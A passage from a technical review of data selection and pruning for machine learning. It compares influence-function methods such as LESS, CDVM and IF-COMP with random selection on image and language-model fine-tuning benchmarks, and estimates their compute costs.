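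On a small part of CIFAR-10, CDVM beat random selection by 11.6 points with 5% of the data, 10.5 points with 10%, and 2.5 points with 30%. Ranking by Banzhaf values, which come from the same kind of retraining, beat random selection by only 1.7 points at 5%, so the limit on support accounts for about 10 of the 11.6 points. CDVM takes a lot of compute. Brajovic and colleagues trained 5,000 models on random subsets to estimate T, and the method must be solved again for each subset size. The best 5% of the data is not always contained in the best 15%, so no single ranking can be ideal for every size.

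### Failures shared with checkpoint scores

Every failure of one-model scores in these tests also occurs with other kinds of scores. EL2N, GraNd, forgetting scores and Banzhaf values use early checkpoints, whole training runs or many models, and all can do worse than random selection when little data remains. The complexity gap, which needs no trained network, also stops working well under heavy pruning. Ng and colleagues made the only direct comparison. Where pruning failed worst, the two one-model scores did better than the three that use more information.

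More information about training may still help if the score rewards something other than difficulty. Nagaraj, Ravikumar and Roy (2025), in *Coresets from Trajectories*, record each example's loss at every checkpoint and keep the examples whose loss rises and falls with the average loss on validation images of the same class. The method favours typical examples over hard ones and takes the same number from each class. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, it usually matched or beat other leading methods, and otherwise trailed them by less than one percentage point. It needs the checkpoints and a separate validation set, so someone with only the final model cannot use it.

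Some of the repairs can work with only a final model. InfoMax can take both its scores and its similarities from one trained network, and CCS can use any score. No published test has combined either method with IF-COMP, but Brajovic and colleagues tested a selection rule by Yang and colleagues that is based on influence functions. The rule estimates how removing each example would change the parameters, then discards a group of examples whose changes nearly cancel out.

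On the small part of CIFAR-10, this rule reached 45.6% accuracy with 5% of the data, compared with 43.1% for CDVM and 31.5% for random selection. The 45.6% figure is optimistic because Brajovic and colleagues reported the rule's best result over several settings. The rule is also unreliable. On pol, another dataset in the same benchmark, it reached 35.0% with 5% of the data, while random selection reached 66.8%.

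## Tests of data selection for language models

In pruning tests on images, researchers shrink a dataset and then test the network on new images of the same kind. Developers of language models more often start with a large, mixed pool of instructions and answers and want to fine-tune a model for one task, such as solving maths problems. They collect a few examples of that task, called the target set, and rank the examples in the pool by their estimated influence on the loss over the target set. An unusual example therefore ranks high only if it seems relevant to the task.

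In *LESS* (2024), Xia, Malladi and colleagues introduced the method that most of these tests include. LESS first fine-tunes the model with LoRA for four epochs on a random 5% of the pool and saves a checkpoint after each epoch. At each checkpoint k, it computes the gradient g′ₖ of the target loss and, for every example in the pool, the update uₖ that the Adam optimizer would make on that example. The score is

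Σ ηₖ cos(g′ₖ, uₖ),

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two and ηₖ is the step size. This is TracIn adapted to Adam, without the lengths of the gradients and without a curvature matrix. LESS keeps the examples with the highest scores. With 5% of a pool of 270,000 examples, it beat random selection by 0.6 to 3.7 points in nine combinations of model and benchmark.

Computing the gradients for Llama-2-7B took 48 hours on one A100 GPU. Some later tests save time by using a single checkpoint. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026), for example, computes all its influence scores for Llama-3.1-8B from one checkpoint of a short warm-up run.

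### One checkpoint or four

Xia and colleagues varied the source of the gradients. The table gives the average score of Llama-2-7B on three benchmarks after training on the selected 5% of the data.

| Selection | Average score |
|---|---|
| Random | 46.0 |
| Gradients from the base model, without a warm-up | 46.2 |
| One warm-up checkpoint | 47.8 |
| Four warm-up checkpoints | 49.3 |
| Checkpoints from a warm-up on the whole pool | 50.5 |

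With a single checkpoint, LESS kept just over half of its gain over random selection. Gradients from the base model were almost useless for selecting data, but that test also left out Adam's adjustments because the base model's optimizer state was not available. We therefore can't tell how much of the drop in performance came from skipping the warm-up. Running a warm-up on a downloaded base model requires extra training, so LESS with one checkpoint is a one-model score only for someone who already has a model fine-tuned on similar data.

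*Towards Faithful Data Selection* (2026) gives less direct evidence on the number of checkpoints. It used a different gradient method to choose 10% of CIFAR-100, and a ResNet-18 trained on that subset reached 28.8% accuracy whether the method used one checkpoint or twenty. That result is for images and networks trained from scratch.

Chai, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *On Training Data Influence of GPT Models*, used TracIn and Grad-Dot to predict the final loss of language models on test examples. For models with 410 million and one billion parameters, the two methods ranked the test examples almost identically, with average rank correlations of about 0.42 and 0.45 with the true losses. But Grad-Dot was far worse at predicting the size of the loss, with a mean squared error of 6.5 on the smaller model, compared with 0.4 for TracIn with every step. The similar rankings are weak evidence for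 using one checkpoint, because they rank test examples, and differences in the starting loss may explain much of the agreement.

### When the top scores all come from one source

Su, Zhang and Zhang (2026) show in *Refreshing LESS, Selecting Better* that a simple ranking can fail badly. Their pool contained 5,000 grade-school maths problems from GSM8K and 5,000 general instructions from Dolly. The target was GSM8K. They scored the pool with LESS-style gradients from one checkpoint of the four-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B-Base, then fine-tuned the model on 1,000 selected examples. They repeated this with three seeds, each with a new sample of the pool. The table gives average accuracy on the GSM8K test problems and on ASDiv, another maths dataset.

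| How they chose the 1,000 examples | GSM8K | ASDiv |
|---|---|---|
| Highest scores, all gradients fresh | 26.3% | 16.3% |
| Random, with prompt lengths like those of the highest-scoring examples | 32.3% | 17.0% |
| Random | 38.9% | 24.8% |
| Highest scores within quotas, 30% of gradients fresh | 51.0% | 31.9% |
| Highest scores within quotas, all gradients fresh | 55.3% | 33.9% |

On every seed, the 1,000 highest-scoring examples were all GSM8K problems, and most had prompts of about 30 to 65 words. Out-of-date gradients can't explain this failure, because Su and colleagues recomputed every gradient at the checkpoint used for selection.

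The quotas required 500 examples from each source, split equally among four ranges of prompt length. Each range contained a quarter of that source's examples, so a random draw would fill the quotas almost evenly anyway. The lead over random selection must therefore come mostly from how the scores ranked examples within each group. In a smaller test on one seed, accuracy was 22% without quotas, 10% with quotas for length alone, 41% with quotas for source alone and 65.5% with both.

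The results vary widely between seeds. Selection by the highest scores was 33 points behind random selection on one seed, 4.5 points behind on another and level on the third, so one seed accounts for most of the average deficit. Quotas with fresh gradients were more consistent, beating random selection by 13 to 19 points on all three seeds.

It is still odd that replacing half of the maths problems with general instructions helped so much on a maths test. All the fine-tuned models scored below the base model's published results. Su and colleagues attribute this to the chat format of the training data and the strict scoring of answers. The experiment may therefore partly measure which subset least damages how the model writes its answers.

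Quotas also require knowing which sources matter. Su and colleagues tried replacing the source labels with clusters of similar gradients. On one seed, this gave an accuracy of 57.9% with fresh gradients and 46.8% when 30% of the gradients were fresh, compared with 52.9% for random selection.

Top-ranked examples can be redundant even when they don't all come from one source. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of choosing examples from the same LESS gradients. LESS's own rule scores each candidate by its highest similarity to any target example and keeps those with the highest scores. It did worse than the alternatives on three of five tasks. For small subsets, it usually worked best to go through the target examples in turn and take the closest remaining candidate for each.

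Redundancy does more harm when the subset is small. In *Query-based Submodular Data Selection for Efficient Instruction Tuning* (2026), the result for LESS on one benchmark fell by 5.0% when the selected share of the pool dropped from 5% to 0.5%, while the result for a method that also rewarded variety fell by 3.2%.

### What fresh gradients are worth

A developer who selects data repeatedly during training could recompute every gradient each time or reuse old ones. Su and colleagues stored the gradients of the data pool at training step 80 and combined them with new target gradients at step 120. These scores had a rank correlation of 0.95 to 0.99 with scores computed entirely from new gradients. The top 1,000 examples still differed by 10% to 22%, because small changes in score can move examples across the cutoff.

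They then recomputed gradients only for the 30% of examples with the highest old scores. This recovered the same top 1,000 in all seven settings they tried, which covered two models, two pools and two target tasks. On one graphics processor, the time for a round of selection fell from 4,049 to 1,201 seconds, a factor of 3.37. The first round still has to compute every gradient, so the overall speedup is a factor of 1.54 over two rounds and 2.29 over five.

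The quotas require good scores throughout the pool. Refreshing only the top 30% left most of the Dolly examples with old scores, and GSM8K accuracy was 4.3 points lower than with fully fresh gradients. Retraining on the same subset with a different seed typically changes accuracy by about as much, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the old gradients. Refreshing 30% within each group recovered at least 99% of the intended subset for the GSM8K target, but Su and colleagues did not train models on those selections.

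How long gradients stay useful depends on the stage of training. Gradients from step 40 recovered only 57% to 77% of the top 1,000 at step 120, whereas those from step 80 still recovered 69% at step 320. Only a late checkpoint can therefore represent its neighbours fairly well. In these experiments, the choice between a plain ranking and quotas mattered far more than the age of the gradients.

### Influence against random selection

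Random selection is a strong baseline, and how other methods compare with it depends on the pool, the task and the subset size. In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) selected 10,000 examples from a pool of 200,000 for each of seven tasks and trained Llama-2-7B on them.

| Method | Average over seven tasks |
|---|---|
| Highest perplexity | 34.2 |
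| Random | 40.9 |
| Random, balanced across sources | 42.2 |
| LESS | 44.2 |
| RDS+ | 46.4 |

Perplexity measures the model's loss on a text. RDS+ compares examples by the base model's internal activations and needs no gradients. LESS beat both kinds of random selection on average, but its lead over plain random selection came mostly from AlpacaEval, a test of general chat, where it was almost 20 points ahead. Without that task, its average lead would be only 0.7 points, and on a coding task it was 7 points behind. Ivison and colleagues did not run LESS on their full pool of 5.8 million examples because it would have required three passes of gradient computation. On that pool, RDS+ scored 50.5 and random selection scored 40.7.

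Nayak and colleagues found the clearest evidence that gradient scores contain useful information. They sorted a pool of training examples into ten groups by similarity to the target set and trained Llama-2-7B on 500 examples from each group. With LESS gradients, the loss on the target examples rose steadily from the most similar group to the least similar. Sorting by activations or text embeddings produced no consistent trend. But lower loss did not always mean better answers. LESS gave the best test results on three of five tasks, and random selection caught up on some tasks as the subsets grew. With a different pool, activations and embeddings matched or beat LESS.

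In *ClusterUCB* (2025), gradient-based methods also beat random selection by a large margin in average score across four benchmarks. Scoring a well-chosen 20% of the pool matched full scoring on most of the benchmarks.

These comparisons give every method the same number of training examples but leave out the computation used for scoring. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (Yin and Rush, 2024) counts the computation for both scoring and training. Computing an example's gradient takes about as much computation as training on it once, or three times as much as running the model on it once. Scoring a whole pool therefore takes about as much computation as training on all of it for one epoch. If one such epoch already gives the best possible result, as the paper's simplified analysis assumes, gradient selection with a model of the same size can never do better than using the same computation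 for training. The assumption can fail, since training on the 5% of the pool chosen by LESS sometimes gave better results than training on the whole pool.

Yin and Rush trained more than 600 models to compare ways of selecting training data. With the same amount of training data, the gradient-based method LESS consistently gave the best results. With the same total computation, simple word matching and text embeddings did better than LESS for models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. LESS became competitive when a 7-billion-parameter model chose the data for one with 70 billion. Reusing the gradients for many tasks also helped, but LESS needed 20 tasks to outperform the best methods that need less computation.

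The timings from Su and colleagues support the same conclusion. Training on 1,000 examples took about 1,430 seconds, so they could have trained on about 3,800 random examples in the time taken by one full round of selection and training. They did not test a random subset of that size, and its result could have been close to 55.3% or well below it.

### Removing harmful examples

Influence scores can also identify examples to discard. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, tested this on about 8,500 pairs of summaries in which people had marked the better one, a kind of data that often contains mistakes. They trained Llama-3.2-1B to predict the preferred summary. They then used the final model to estimate each pair's influence on 100 validation pairs, using conjugate gradients to account for the curvature.

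Removing the most harmful 10% of training points and retraining raised accuracy by 1.5 points over training on everything, and did better than removing 10% at random or by gradient similarity. The gain over full training was not statistically significant, since the margin of error with 1,000 test pairs is about three points.

Gradient similarity, which leaves out the curvature, did about as well as random removal at finding harmful pairs. It was better at finding helpful ones. Removing the 30% it ranked as most helpful reduced accuracy to chance, while removing those ranked as most helpful by influence functions reduced it to about 56%. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias suggest that curvature matters mainly around harmful examples. But they also report that the two methods agreed strongly on which pairs were worst. Removing similar sets of pairs should have similar effects, so much of the difference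 on harmful pairs may be noise. Their solver also estimated the curvature matrix from a new batch of 20 pairs at each step, although the conjugate gradient method is meant for a fixed matrix.

In *Influence Functions for Efficient Data Selection in Reasoning*, Humane, Cudrano and colleagues (2025) pruned LIMO, a small, carefully chosen set of maths problems with worked solutions. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on all of it and identified the test problems that the model had learned to solve and those it could no longer solve. They then used EK-FAC at the fine-tuned parameters to select and remove the 10% of examples that contributed least to the new successes and most to the new failures.

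| Training data | GSM8K | OlympiadBench | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of LIMO | 77.2% | 6.9% | 8.1% |
| Random 90% | 78.4% | 8.7% | 10.9% |
| 90% chosen by RDS+ | 80.2% | 8.8% | 8.1% |
| 90% chosen by influence | 81.1% | 8.8% | 11.6% |

Selection by influence scored highest or tied for highest on all three tests, but each figure comes from one training run. On AMC23, its lead over random selection was two correct answers out of 320. Removing a random 10% of the data also beat using the full dataset on every test, which suggests that differences of a point or two mean little.

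The same subsets gave no consistent advantage when Humane and colleagues trained a model from another family, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. When Su and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on examples chosen with Qwen3-4B, it scored 39.7% on GSM8K, compared with 42.7% when trained on a random subset. However, Xia and colleagues found that Mistral-7B did better on all three benchmarks when trained on examples chosen with Llama-2-7B than on randomly selected ones. Scores from one model can therefore help select data for another, but not reliably.

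### Difficulty scores and the cost of complexity scores

None of these studies tested IF-COMP. The closest is *Rethinking Data Selection* (Pandia, Misra and Ettinger, 2026), which ranked examples by five measures of difficulty. One was perplexity, which corresponds to the error term in IF-COMP. The others used changes in the model's confidence or gradients during training, or a comparison of two fine-tuned models. On three sets of multiple-choice questions, random selection was often best for both Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B.

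Data selection sometimes did much worse than random choice. Pandia and colleagues selected training examples from a mixed set of 50,000 instructions. Training on the 1% with the highest perplexity gave a score of 11.5% on a set of reasoning tasks, compared with 47.4% for a random 1%. When they kept 5%, the gap was less than two points.

They blame poor coverage and report correlations of −0.71 to −0.90 between accuracy and how far a subset's mix of topics differed from the full data. These correlations probably overstate the effect, because they combine subsets of different sizes, and larger subsets have both better coverage and higher accuracy. A method that clusters the data and takes one example from each cluster provides better evidence. It matched random selection on the question sets and usually beat it on the mixed instructions. Choosing the example with the highest perplexity in each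 cluster did not improve results further.

Ordinary self-influence would be feasible at this scale with a curvature estimate like the one Humane and colleagues computed. IF-COMP would take far more computation because it needs a gradient for every possible label, and a language model has a new set of labels at every position in the text. Su and colleagues needed 3,936 seconds to compute 10,000 gradients, or about 0.39 seconds each. At that speed, a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would need about 11 hours per position on one graphics processor.

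| What to score | Gradients | Time |
|---|---|---|
| The recorded answers of 10,000 examples | 10,000 | 66 minutes |
| Every possible next token at one position | 100,000 | 11 hours |
| Every possible next token in one 100-token answer | 10 million | 46 days |
| The same for 10,000 examples | 100 billion | about 1,250 years |

Running the model once per position and reusing the result for every token would reduce this computation by only about a third, because most of it goes into the gradients. Forward-pass estimates of influence, such as those in *ZOIF* (2026), avoid computing gradients but would still have to account for every possible token.

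Sampling labels from the model's predictions would save much more time. With ten tokens sampled at each position, processing the 10,000 examples would take 46 days. Treating the whole answer as the label would be faster still. With ten sampled answers per example, computing the gradients would take 11 hours, plus the time to generate the answers.

High temperatures would make sampled answers less useful. At β = 0.001, the value Ng and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, a language model would choose tokens almost uniformly from its vocabulary, and nearly every sampled answer would be gibberish. The model might work with β closer to 1, as the CIFAR-100 network did, but then the parametric complexity might add little to the plain loss.
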